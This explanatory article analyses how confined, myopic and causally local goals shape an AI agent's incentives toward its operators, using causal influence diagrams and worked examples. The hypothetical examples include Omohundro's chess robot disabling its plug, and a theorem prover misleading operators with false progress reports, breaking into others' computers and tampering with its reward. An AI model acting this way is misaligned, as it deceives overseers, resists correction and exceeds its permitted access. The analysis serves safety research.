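# Sandboxed and causally local goals as a limit on an AI agent's stake in the outside world

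## What a confined goal is and what it is meant to prevent

A confined goal is an objective for an artificial agent whose value depends only on the state of a chosen domain, regardless of what causes that state. The domain can be a simulated world, a mathematics problem or the contents of a sealed room. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions based on the results it predicts for them. People who propose confined goals want a very capable agent to do useful work, such as producing a proof, without having any reason to interfere with anything else. Above all, they don't want it to interfere with its operators, the people or processes outside the agent that can halt, change or retrain it.

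The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea as "domesticity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes a domestic AI as one whose goals limit the range of things it wants to interfere with, and lists oracles (systems that only answer questions) as an example. *AIs in virtual worlds*, an online post, describes a more specific design in which an AI has goals inside a virtual world and shuts down at once if it detects that people outside are affecting that world.

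Even a confined domain depends on the outside world. A simulation stops when somebody switches off the computer, and a proof stays unfinished if somebody retrains the prover halfway through.

### Utility, instrumental goals and corrigibility

An agent's objective is the standard by which it ranks outcomes. The usual mathematical form is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better. Since an agent rarely knows exactly what an action will lead to, it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability given that action. When writers on this subject say that an agent "cares about" or "wants" something, they may mean only that the thing changes this number.

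An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals only as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of tax returns. People fill them in to avoid trouble that would get in the way of what they actually want, though nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom defends two theses in that paper, one encouraging for confined goals and the other discouraging. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a system far more capable than any human might exist solely to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A powerful agent with a very narrow goal is therefore possible, and Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create than one with human-like values. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals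 help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. If so, knowing that an agent's final goal is narrow does little to help us predict how the agent will pursue it.

Staying in operation is one of these convergent goals. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future can usually do more for that goal by being around, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It also has a reason to keep its current goal, because it will do less for that goal if it later acquires a different one. These are reasons to resist shutdown and retraining, which operators need to be able to impose when something has gone wrong.

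*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) says that a corrigible system must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report the breakage. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, defines corrigible goals more narrowly, as those that allow changes requested through designated channels. It also points out that resistance to correction is already a problem during training, because many partially learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further updates.

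### Omohundro's chess robot

The standard illustration is a robot whose goal concerns only chess. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used it at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, as a reply to anyone who would find chess machines a more comfortable subject than military robots (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, transcript). If the robot starts behaving badly and somebody tries to unplug it, a sufficiently capable robot will act to prevent this, because an unplugged robot plays no more games. Any action that lets somebody unplug it therefore scores very low by the robot's own standard.

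Suppose the robot earns one point per win, wins five games a day, and is due to run for a hundred days. Undisturbed, it would score 500. If there is a one-in-five chance that its owner unplugs it for good after day 20, when it has 100 points, its expected score falls to 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 100 = 420. If it could spend one day disabling the plug and play on the other 99, it would score 495, so a robot that maximises expected wins would disable the plug. If the chance of unplugging were only one in a hundred, its expected score would be 496 if it left the plug alone. That is four points less than if there were no chance of being unplugged, but one point more than it would score by disabling the plug.

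The chess robot's utility function places no value on its own survival or on its owner. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes what else could follow from such a goal. If the robot expects its owner to keep trying to switch it off, it has a reason to kill the owner, since a utility function about chess puts no negative weight on murder. It would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

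Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says he picked chess because it is simple and seems harmless, and that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal. He allows for "perverse" exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as an obstacle to nearly every goal, names two others: goals that an agent achieves almost instantly, and agents whose planning horizon is shorter than the time their goal takes. Both exceptions depend on time rather than subject matter, so the logic applies equally to a goal about chess and a goal about world trade if each takes a year.

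The paper also claims only a direction for the incentive and leaves open what a particular agent would do about it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers in this area move too quickly from the incentive to the behaviour. An agent may not pursue power even if power would make it more likely to achieve its goal. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of other people. He also doubts that artificial agents will necessarily be well described as maximising anything.

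This is a fair point against sweeping predictions, and it is why the chess robot should be read as an argument about incentives. Whether present language models resist shutdown is a question for experiment. The point is less reassuring about confined goals than about AI in general, though. Thorstad stays out of the bank because he cares about things other than money, whereas an agent whose entire objective is confined to a chessboard is designed to have no such other concerns. A developer who wants the agent to have scruples of that kind has to add them from outside the confined goal, and then that goal is no longer the only thing restraining the agent.

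### A box limits reach, a confined goal limits concern

Confining a goal is different from confining an agent. *Superintelligence 13*, the guide to the preceding part of Bostrom's book, classes boxing, which means minimising the interaction between the AI and the outside world, as "capability control", the methods that limit what an AI can do. Domesticity belongs to "motivation selection", the methods that shape what an AI wants. The word "sandbox", for a restricted environment in which an agent is meant to act, makes the two kinds of confinement easy to confuse, because a developer can restrict an agent's environment without giving it a goal limited to that environment.

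An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist anywhere in the universe is boxed but has no confined goal if its computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete (the concrete comes from *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It). Its goal covers the whole universe, but it can't affect any of it. An AI whose utility depends only on the positions in one simulated chess game has a confined goal, even if it runs unboxed on a machine with an open internet connection and permission to execute whatever code it writes. It can reach a great deal outside the game, but nothing beyond the board affects its utility.

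A well-known weakness of boxing an AI is that a perfect box would also stop it from doing anything useful, such as curing cancer. If Anyone Builds It imagines an AI that is allowed to talk only to one person, Alice, in the hope of getting new technology from it. Alice would have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, so the AI would be acting on the world through her. The page adds that the debate is now rather quaint, since AI companies make every effort to connect their systems to the internet.

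A second objection applies even to a box that works. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. Such a system always has a reason to search for a way around its restraints, and they would rather not run that search, even if they expected it to fail. Omohundro made much the same point in his 2008 talk when he said that a capable system would treat barriers against self-modification as problems to solve.

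Confined goals appeal to people who take these objections seriously, because a confined goal is supposed to remove an AI's motive to escape and leave its abilities intact. *Superintelligence 14* notes that a developer could also use both methods, physically trapping an AI and making sure it does not want to escape.

### The hope, step by step

Spelled out, the case for a confined goal runs like this:

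1. The agent's goal covers only the domain.
2. So events outside the domain do not matter to the agent.
3. So the agent has no reason to interfere with them.

The first step is a design problem that may be hard to solve, but it is clear enough what success would be. The third follows from the second, because interference takes effort, and an agent gains nothing by spending effort on events that don't affect its score. However, an agent with no reason to interfere with the outside world might still damage it while pursuing its goal, because it would have no reason to avoid doing so. It would also fall well short of what Soares and colleagues call corrigible, since it would have no motive to repair its off-switch if the switch broke, even though it would have no motive to resist it.

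The second step is the disputed one. It assumes that if the goal does not count outside events, those events make no difference to how well the goal is met. The chess robot's utility function counts only wins, not the position of a plug in a wall socket, but the robot cannot keep winning if it is unplugged. Making the goal modest does not obviously help. A commenter on *Superintelligence 14* was surprised that Bostrom called domesticity easier to implement than a direct specification of human values, since he had warned that an AI tasked with making exactly ten paperclips might end up covering the universe with computing hardware.

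*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, defends the second step and calls Omohundro's argument a major mistake. Programmers define a chess program's goal relative to a search space, the set of positions and moves that the program goes through. On this view, the goal has no meaning outside that space, so a program could not, by definition, step outside the game to win it.

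The post is right about ordinary chess programs. A program that represents only positions and legal moves will never form a plan about a wall socket, however much computing power it gets. But limits on ability and knowledge protect the owner here, since the program has no outside actions available and no picture of the outside world. The narrow goal adds no protection. The post nearly concedes this with its example of a military drone that has learned chess: if the drone can identify and kill combatants, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent. The drone can have the same goal as the program. Even for the program, pulling the plug changes what happens on the board, because a game that would have ended in checkmate now stops at move twenty.

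The design in *AIs in virtual worlds* implies that outside events can matter to an agent with a confined goal. The paper describes a deterministic, turn-based virtual world that includes the AI. It also defines a wider class of worlds, identical except that random influences can enter, which is how the AI would model people interfering from outside. If outside events could not matter to the agent, the design would need neither the wider class nor the instruction to shut down when an influence appears.

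An agent has a stake in an event if the event changes how well its objective is met, whether or not the agent can influence the event. An agent with a stake but no influence is safe only while it remains powerless. If it has no stake, it has nothing to gain from interfering, even when it can. The incentive to interfere therefore comes from having both a stake and influence, and researchers have since turned this condition into a formal test on diagrams of cause and effect.

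## Deciding where the goal stops: place, time and cause

A designer has to specify what the agent's objective counts before drawing such a diagram. The objective can be limited by place (only this room matters), time (only the next hour matters) or cause (only results the agent brings about in approved ways matter). Proposals for safe AI often conflate these limits.

Bostrom's domesticity means giving a system motives that keep it acting on a small scale, in a narrow context and through a limited set of kinds of action. According to *Superintelligence 14*, part of the appeal is that the AI deals with a simpler world, so the designer has less to specify. The usual example is an oracle, but the 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* reports that even an oracle is hard to control.

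Limiting a system to answering questions restricts its actions but does not determine its goal. Bostrom rejects the goal of answering every question as accurately as possible, partly because it would give the system a reason to get people to ask it easy questions. He suggests that the system aim to answer correctly while minimizing its impact on the world, not counting any impact that results from accurate, non-manipulative answers. This goal is modest but not confined, because how well the system meets it depends on the state of the whole world. It also requires a measure of impact that matches people's sense of which impacts are large.

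*Superintelligence 14* describes domesticity as making an AI care about only a small part of the world and not want to interfere with the rest to improve that part. These requirements are separate. Omohundro's chess robot meets the first, since it cares only about chess, but it still has a reason to disable the plug.

### How far away the target lies

Shimi (2020), in *Locality of goals*, ranks goals by how far from the system somebody has to look to check whether it has achieved them. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be, "keep this room at 23 °C" is less local, and "nobody anywhere dies of cancer" is much less local still. Shimi tentatively defines a goal's locality, within a model of the world that includes the system, as proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the smallest ball centred on the system that contains everything needed to evaluate the goal.

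The idea owes something to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of thermostats. A simple thermostat would control the water in a tank just as well as the heat in a room if somebody connected it to different equipment, so its goal is about the state of its sensor. If it also had a camera, a GPS position and some ability to reason, it would be harder to imagine it doing any job except heating this particular room, and its goal would then be about the world outside its sensor.

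Shimi connects each end of the scale with a different danger. A system whose goal concerns its own input may tamper with that input, which is usually called wireheading. For example, it may warm the sensor with a match and leave the room cold. A system whose goal concerns the environment may pursue the convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, and may destroy valuable things that its goal does not cover.

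Researchers dispute how strong the danger is at the far end. Thorstad examines the leading defences of instrumental convergence and finds that none supports a version strong enough to show that artificial agents will disempower humanity. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what decision theory implies for an agent with randomly selected desires, and does find some biases, including one towards preserving those desires and one towards choices that leave less to chance. The second bias weakens the hope that a nearby target is enough, because an agent can try to leave less to chance about a sensor on its own casing as well as about a distant galaxy. But designers do not pick goals at random, so Gallow's result does not settle what any particular confined goal would lead to.

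A more basic problem with using distance as a safety measure is that Shimi's ball contains what somebody needs to check the goal, which may be much less than what the agent needs to achieve it. Suppose a system's goal is for its sensor to read 23 for the next fifty years. Somebody could check this from the sensor alone, but keeping the reading steady that long takes electricity and spare parts, and requires that nobody replace the sensor with a newer model. A goal like this could encourage both tampering and resource acquisition.

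A commenter on Shimi's post raises two more problems with the definition. The goal of keeping a room warm stops being local if somebody moves the room to the other side of the continent. Caring about one vase at the far end of the galaxy also scores the same as caring about the entire galaxy, so the commenter suggests measuring the region's size separately from its distance. Shimi offers the definition as a first exploration, and it is useful as one. For an actual specification, it would be better to list what the domain contains than to give a radius.

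### What a deadline does

Temporal myopia means caring only about outcomes within a short time. Shimi treats it as a kind of locality, because the ball can extend into the future as well as through space. A robot's goal of twitching as much as possible in the next second is more local than a goal of doing so forever.

A goal can be "short" in two ways, and a specification should make clear which is meant. If someone wants an ice cream, the goal ends once they have eaten it. If someone wants to eat an ice cream within four hours of every moment, the goal never ends, even though they can check any given moment by looking no more than four hours away from it. Shimi calls the first goal short-term and the second short-sighted.

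The strictest form is time-limited myopia, in which an agent gives no weight to any reward after the present step (Xu and Hubinger, 2021, *Open Problems in Myopia*). Xu and Hubinger hope it might rule out a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later, since such a system would have to give up reward now for reward later. Their test case is a button that gains the agent 1 point in this episode but loses it 10 points in the next. A time-limited myopic agent should press it every time.

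Limiting a goal by time has one advantage over limiting it by place, because causes run forward in time. Nothing that happens after six o'clock can change whether a proof existed at six, so an agent whose goal covers only the period up to six has no stake in whether its operators retrain it at seven. A goal limited to one room lacks this protection, because an event outside the room at noon can easily change what is in the room at one o'clock.

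Several of the open problems that Xu and Hubinger describe are ways in which later events matter to a myopic agent all the same:

- **Superrationality** is reasoning that treats one's own choice as a guide to what similar reasoners choose. If the agent presses the button, its predecessor probably pressed too, and the agent ends up with 1 − 10 = −9 points. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, and it gets 0. Refraining leaves it 9 points better off, even though it does not care about the next episode.
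- **Anthropic uncertainty** is uncertainty about which step the agent is at. Suppose the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that gives probability *p* to being past that step expects 1 − 10*p* from pressing, so it refrains if *p* is above 10%.
- **Counterfactual mugging** involves an agent that can take 1 point and stop, or lose 1 point so that its predecessor gains 10. If it suspects that it is a simulation, which its predecessor is running to decide whether it should exist, it may choose to pay.

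In each of these cases, the earlier agent resembles the later one, predicts it or cannot tell which of the two it is. The later agent does not cause anything that happened earlier. Xu and Hubinger propose a deliberately "dumb" decision theory as a remedy. An agent that follows it always assumes it knows who it is, never cooperates with its copies and never turns itself into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory, which ranks actions only by what they cause, meets some of these conditions but fails the last, because an agent that uses it could often do better by rewriting itself.

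Two simpler problems probably matter more to somebody specifying a confined goal. First, a myopic agent can have any goal, including never pressing the button. Xu and Hubinger note that every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that an agent is myopic never guarantees that it is safe. Second, the agent can tamper within the time allowed. An agent that wants its operator's immediate approval has an incentive to alter the operator's brain chemistry straight away.

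A short horizon also doesn't limit how much of the world the agent uses before time runs out. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, more than seven times round the Earth, so physics does not confine even an agent with a one-second horizon to one building. How much it could do in that time depends on its abilities and connections, which are matters for the people who build the box.

### A boundary and a deadline together

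A boundary limits what the agent cares about and a deadline limits when, so it makes sense to try both. For example, an agent whose goal is for a certain file to contain a valid proof at six o'clock today has no reason to gather resources for next year and no interest in any other file.

The deadline also helps with Bostrom's worry about modest goals. An agent that must make exactly ten paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made ten. It can always raise the probability a little by counting again with better sensors and more computers, and if nothing else matters to it, there is no point at which it should stop. With a deadline, counting after six cannot change how many paperclips there were at six. (An agent that doubts its own clock may carry on for a while, just in case.)

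But the operators may stop the run at three, and that matters to the agent as much as it would have without the deadline. The agent still has a stake in every outside event that can affect the file before six. The deadline also limits only what counts toward the agent's score, not how long the effects of its actions last. A prover short of computing power might give a stranger permanent access to its machine in exchange for an hour on a bigger one. The trade would not lower its score, and the stranger would still have access next year.

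The combination does close the gap in one extreme case, if nothing else within 30 metres of the domain can affect it. Light needs 200 nanoseconds to travel 30 metres and back, so in a shorter run the agent cannot change anything outside and benefit from the change. A three-gigahertz processor completes only 600 cycles in that time, too few to prove anything interesting. For any run long enough to be useful, the designer has to deal with the routes by which outside events reach the domain.

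### Confined goals and causally local goals

A confined goal depends only on the state of its domain, however that state came about. A causally local goal counts only those effects of the agent's actions that reach the domain without passing through the outside world. For example, both goals could be for the same file to contain a proof. If the proof exists because the agent talked somebody out of switching it off, the agent gets credit for the proof under the confined goal but not under the causally local one.

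A little notation makes the difference exact. Let *a* be what the agent does, and let *g*(*a*) be the resulting state of the outside world, including whatever the operators decide. The final state of the domain depends on both, so write it as *f*(*a*, *g*(*a*)), and let *u* be the score that the objective gives to that state. Then:

- An agent with a confined goal chooses *a* to maximise *u*(*f*(*a*, *g*(*a*))).
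- An agent with a causally local goal chooses *a* to maximise *u*(*f*(*a*, *w*₀)), where *w*₀ is the state the outside world would have been in if the agent had taken some default action, such as simply getting on with its work.

Where chance is involved, both agents maximise the expected value of these scores. In the second formula the outside world stays at *w*₀ whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by manipulating it. The agent's expected score still depends on *w*₀ and is lower if the operators are likely to halt the run. The agent therefore still has a stake in whether it is halted, but it gets no credit for preventing a halt.

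Ignoring certain routes has a precedent in *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019), which describes agents that optimise through some channels of influence and not others. Ordinary belief works this way. When a belief doesn't match the world, people correct the belief, although changing the world would also remove the mismatch. Demski suggests that respecting an off-button could be similar. He used to expect attempts to engineer such agents to fail, because an agent can usually do better by using every channel it has, but he also observes that partial agency is common in nature and that learning processes seem to encourage it.

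An exchange in the comments on Demski's essay shows why a time limit on a goal can't replace a causal one. Wei Dai pointed out that a perfectly myopic system, which cares only about its error on the current question, might still take over the computer and overwrite the stored record of that error. Demski agreed that myopia and a causal limit are different conditions, and that myopia may be the weaker one.

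### A theorem prover under both readings

Suppose a prover has ten hours to put a valid proof of one conjecture into a file. It scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it simply works on the proof, it has a 90% chance of succeeding in the full ten hours and a 40% chance of finishing within five. There is a 20% chance that the operators will stop it after five hours. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 under either goal.

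Suppose the prover could also spend half an hour writing a misleading progress report, which would make the operators certain to let it continue. The lost time would cut its chance of success to 88% in a full run and 36% in a halted one. With a confined goal, the report is worth writing, because it guarantees a full run and the prover scores 0.88. With a causally local goal, the prover has to assess the report as though the risk of being stopped were still 20%. Writing the report then scores 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.776, which is less than the prover would score by continuing to work.

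The table adds three more options, with invented figures worked out in the same way.

| What the prover does | Confined goal | Causally local goal |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the proof | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Misleads the operators so that they let it run | 0.88 | 0.776 |
| Breaks into a neighbour's computers for extra power | 0.916 | 0.74 |
| Asks a mathematician for a missing lemma | 0.888 | 0.776 |
| Turns off its own activity log to speed up its search, which alarms the operators | 0.45 | 0.826 |

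The prover with the confined goal would do best by breaking into the neighbour's computers. The causally local goal removes that incentive because the extra computing power would affect the file through the outside world. It also removes the incentive to ask a mathematician for help, for the same reason. A designer who wants the prover to ask questions has to explicitly approve that route and then worry about what else the prover could send through it.

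The last row is the most troubling for the causally local goal. Turning off the log speeds up the search, but it also makes the operators certain to stop the run after five hours. Only the speedup counts toward the causally local goal, so the prover with that goal turns off its log and actually scores 0.45. The prover with the confined goal leaves its log on because it expects the operators to react. An agent that gets no credit for avoiding shutdown has no reason to resist it, but the threat of shutdown also doesn't deter it from anything.

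The designer also has to decide what lies outside the domain. The prover's text reaches the file through a processor and a memory chip. If these belong to the outside world, nothing the prover does counts toward its goal, and it has no reason to act. If the whole computer belongs to the domain, so does the program that lets the operators stop the run, and the prover gets full credit for disabling it.

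### Which reading the proposals intend

Omohundro's chess robot is a good warning because its goal is confined but has no causal limit. Shimi's scale also classifies goals by where their target lies, and time-limited myopia limits how far ahead the target can be. Xu and Hubinger's "dumb" decision theory instead restricts which kinds of influence an agent takes into account, so they distinguish it from time-limited myopia.

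Domesticity, as *Superintelligence 14* uses the term, requires both a confined goal and something like a causally local one. The design in *AIs in virtual worlds* also seems intended to have both, since its shutdown rule is meant to stop the AI from gaining anything by affecting the virtual world through the outside world.

Other proposals keep a confined goal and rely on something else to deal with routes to it through the outside world. A sealed-room design uses physical walls and ends the episode if the operator leaves. STEM AI relies on the system's ignorance, training it on science and mathematics while withholding information about people. The clearest attempts at a causally local goal are path-specific objectives and LCDT. Path-specific objectives score an action only by its effects along approved causal paths. LCDT is a decision theory under which an agent treats its choices as having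 no effect on what other agents decide.

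## Listing the outside events the goal depends on

A causal influence diagram is a graph of cause and effect with marked nodes for an agent's decision and its utility. A designer can follow the arrows to check whether the agent could have both a stake in an outside event and a way to influence it. The usual definitions and theorems come from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021).

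### Drawing the diagram

A square marks a decision, a diamond marks a utility, and a circle marks anything else that can vary. An arrow means that one node can directly affect another, and the arrows cannot form a loop. An arrow from a node into a decision means that the agent knows that node's value when it decides.

Take the theorem prover from the previous section, which has ten hours to put a valid proof into a file. Its diagram needs four nodes:

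- *D* is the decision: what the prover does with its time.
- *O* is the operators' choice to let the run continue or stop it after five hours.
- *S* is the state of the sandbox at the end, which here means the contents of the file.
- *U* is the utility: 1 if the file contains a valid proof, 0 if it doesn't.

The prover writes to the file, so there is an arrow from *D* to *S*. The operators read its progress reports and logs, so there is one from *D* to *O*. Stopping the run changes what ends up in the file, which gives an arrow from *O* to *S*. Two routes therefore lead from the decision to the utility:

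*D* → *S* → *U*

*D* → *O* → *S* → *U*

Confining the goal means that the only arrow into *U* comes from *S*. It puts no limit on the arrows into *S*.

Because a missing arrow means that there is no effect, and an arrow means only that one is possible, a designer who is unsure should draw the arrow. It also helps to split the outside world into several nodes, since a single node would hide the part that matters most. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), for example, gives a separate node to the terminal through which people can change the agent's reward function.

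### Value of control

The value of control is what an agent would gain if it could set a variable, even one it cannot in fact reach. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, quote an older definition: the most that a decision maker should pay "a hypothetical wizard" to control the variable. In symbols, a variable *X* has positive value of control if

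max over π of E[*U*] < max over π and *r* of E[*U* when *r* sets *X*]

where π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it decides, and *r* is any rule for setting *X*.

Suppose the prover can only work on its proof, and there is a 20% chance that the operators will stop it. Its expected score is 0.80. With the wizard's help, it would choose a full run and score 0.90, so its value of control over *O* is 0.10.

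The matching test on the diagram is whether a directed path, one that follows the arrows forwards, leads from *X* to *U*. The designer first deletes any arrow that brings the agent information it has no use for. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues give the example of a system that uses a step counter to recommend how many calories somebody should eat. Better firmware in the counter would help the system, because more accurate counts would lead to better advice. A better estimate of walking distance would not help if it were calculated from the step count, which the system already has.

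The value of control can be zero even when the stake is large. If the operators were certain to let the prover finish, the wizard could add nothing, although the prover would still lose a great deal if it were halted. The same is true if the prover already fully controls its operators. The path test is safer for a designer because it flags *O* in both cases.

### The instrumental control incentive

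The value of control is too broad a guide to an agent's behaviour. Carey, Langlois, Everitt and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that a chess program would always benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns at once, even if it has no way to do so. They look instead at how the agent's own decision can affect a variable.

An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence a variable that the agent can affect and that in turn affects its utility. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is a "what if" inside another "what if". Let *X*(*d*) be the value that *X* would have taken if the agent had chosen *d*. Let *U*(*X*(*d*)) be the utility if *X* took that value while everything else followed from what the agent really chose. There is an incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision *d* gives

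E[*U*(*X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*]

with both averages conditional on what the agent observes. In words: if the agent could choose how its decision affects *X* separately from how it affects everything else, would that choice matter to it?

Suppose the prover can now write its misleading report, which guarantees a full run. Writing it is the best policy, with a score of 0.88. In the test for an incentive on *O*, the report and the half hour it takes stay the same, but the operators behave as they would have if the prover had simply worked. The causally local goal scored the report the same way, at 0.776. The two scores differ, so there is an incentive on *O*.

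Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path runs from *D* through *X* to *U*. "Admits" means that at least one set of probabilities and effects consistent with the arrows produces the incentive. If no path leads from *D* to *X*, then *X*(*d*) is the same whatever *d* is. If no path leads from *X* to *U*, changing *X* doesn't affect the utility. Either way the two averages are equal, so there is no incentive. For any diagram that does have a path from *D* through *X* to *U*, they construct a case in which the agent's effect on *X* changes its utility.

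For the prover, *D* → *O* → *S* → *U* is such a path. Restricting *U* to the contents of the file removes any direct arrow from *O* to *U*, but the path through *O* and *S* remains, so the prover may still have an incentive to influence the operators. This is the formal version of the problem with Omohundro's chess robot. The designer can remove the incentive by cutting *D* → *O* or *O* → *S*, or can keep both arrows and exclude the path from the objective, as in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022).

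In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) derive the same path criterion from a definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would serve its goal just as well, provided that action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome. If the prover were guaranteed a full run anyway, it would skip the misleading report and score 0.90, so it writes the report intending to keep the operators from stopping it.

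### Honest influence also passes the test

A prover can have an incentive to control the operators' choice without having an incentive to deceive them. Suppose it can only work normally or turn off its activity log, and turning off the log makes the operators certain to stop it after five hours. It does best by working normally, which scores 0.80. If the operators reacted as though the log were off, it would score 0.40. The two scores differ again, so this prover has an instrumental control incentive on its operators, and that incentive leads it to leave the log on.

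For this problem, Aaron Kingsley Clark suggests a more detailed diagram in *The Veto Variable*, with separate nodes for what the agent does, what the operators observe and what they decide. An arrow runs from the agent's conduct to the operators' observation. Another may run directly from the agent's policy to that observation, which represents tampering with what the operators see. The designer then asks whether the agent's best achievable score would drop if the observation had to be truthful.

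It would drop from 0.88 to 0.80 for the prover with the misleading report and stay at 0.80 for the prover that can only turn off its log. Clark calls the first case capture and the second trust. The distinction is worth the extra nodes because any design in which operators respond to what they see will fail the simpler test, but someone still has to find out whether the tampering arrow exists.

### When the agent cannot reach the operators

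Without the arrow from *D* to *O*, the prover still has a stake in the operators' choice, because that choice affects the file, but the prover cannot influence it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues compare this to wishing gravity were weaker.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a sealed room designed so that the agent can affect the outside world only after it has received all the rewards it cares about. This is meant to keep people outside the room off any causal path from the agent's decisions to its utility. The operator is still on such a path, because he or she sits inside the room, reads the agent's text from a screen and types in its reward.

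The value of control still shows where a missing arrow would matter. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues mention a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the console run arbitrary code. A diagram of that game would probably have left out the arrow from the player's buttons to the program that keeps the score. A designer should therefore list everything with a path to *U* and mark the items the agent can already reach. Those items need attention now, and the rest need protection in case the diagram is wrong.

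### Other outside causes

Operators are only one entry on the first list. For the prover, it would also include at least these:

| Outside cause | Effect on the run | How the agent might reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | A power cut stops the search | The load it puts on the circuit; messages to whoever manages the supply |
| Hardware | A fault can slow the search or corrupt the file | Its choice of computations, which affects heat and wear |
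| Scoring program | A bug or an edit changes what counts as a valid proof | Write access, or an input that exploits a bug |
| Access to data | A library of known results may contain a lemma it needs | Searches, uploads, requests to the library's owners |
| Retraining or updates during the run | The prover's skills or its goal change before it finishes | Any output that people use as training data or feedback |

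Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's reward function is typically a computer program running on a nearby machine. If the prover's utility is whatever this scoring program outputs, the program needs a node with an arrow directly into *U*, and the goal is no longer confined to the file. They distinguish tampering with the program from tampering with the information it receives, so its input needs a node too.

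They also describe a hypothetical agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to design its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. Updates are easy to leave out of a diagram because they arrive rarely and people don't think of them as part of the task. The list can omit retraining that happens after the prover's deadline, but it should include retraining if the goal has no deadline.

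A question-answering system can depend on outside events even though it has no ongoing task. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues consider one whose only goal is to answer correctly. Someone asks it whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. If it answers yes and investors believe it, they may withdraw their money and cause the bankruptcy. The answer can therefore affect its own correctness by changing the state of the world, so the system may have an incentive to choose answers that make themselves true.

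### What the path test leaves out

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues note that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, if the operators stop runs on a fixed timetable, the prover's reports make no difference, even though the diagram has an arrow from *D* to *O*. This possibility is a weak reason to dismiss a path, because Everitt, Ortega and colleagues expect almost all ways of filling in a diagram to produce an incentive wherever the arrows permit one. They base this on an analogy with a known result about statistical dependence in such graphs.

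The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. A path through the operators looks the same as a path through a one-in-a-billion memory fault.

The test also depends on having the right causal graph, which for predicting behaviour is the one the agent believes in. Ward and colleagues use a philosophers' example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Similarly, a prover that wrongly believes its operators read its reports may write misleading ones, even though they will have no effect. The graph can also change during a run, for example if somebody gives the prover network access halfway through, and such diagrams represent these changes poorly.

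Even a correct negative result does not rule out accidental damage. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process, though he had no incentive to destroy it.

Finally, the theorem covers one agent making one decision, whereas a prover makes a great many in ten hours. The usual remedy is to treat the agent's whole policy as a single decision made at the start, but one can also fix how the agent will behave later and test each action separately. *MONA* (2025) uses the second method to analyse agents trained with its proposed technique, which rewards each action only for its immediate results and an overseer's approval. It proves that, at each step, such an agent has a possible control incentive on the current state and the current rewards but on nothing later. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns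 to maximise its total reward, also has one on every later state and reward. The overseer's approval is among the current rewards, so even an agent trained with MONA's technique may have an incentive to influence it.

A full theorem is harder to prove when the agent makes several decisions. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) proves one for what an agent would benefit from knowing, but leaves control incentives to future work. Operators add a further difficulty because they also make decisions, and may change how they supervise the prover once they suspect that it is managing them. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) develops diagrams with several agents, partly so that the incentive tests might be extended to such cases.

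### Human override as a cost for almost any goal

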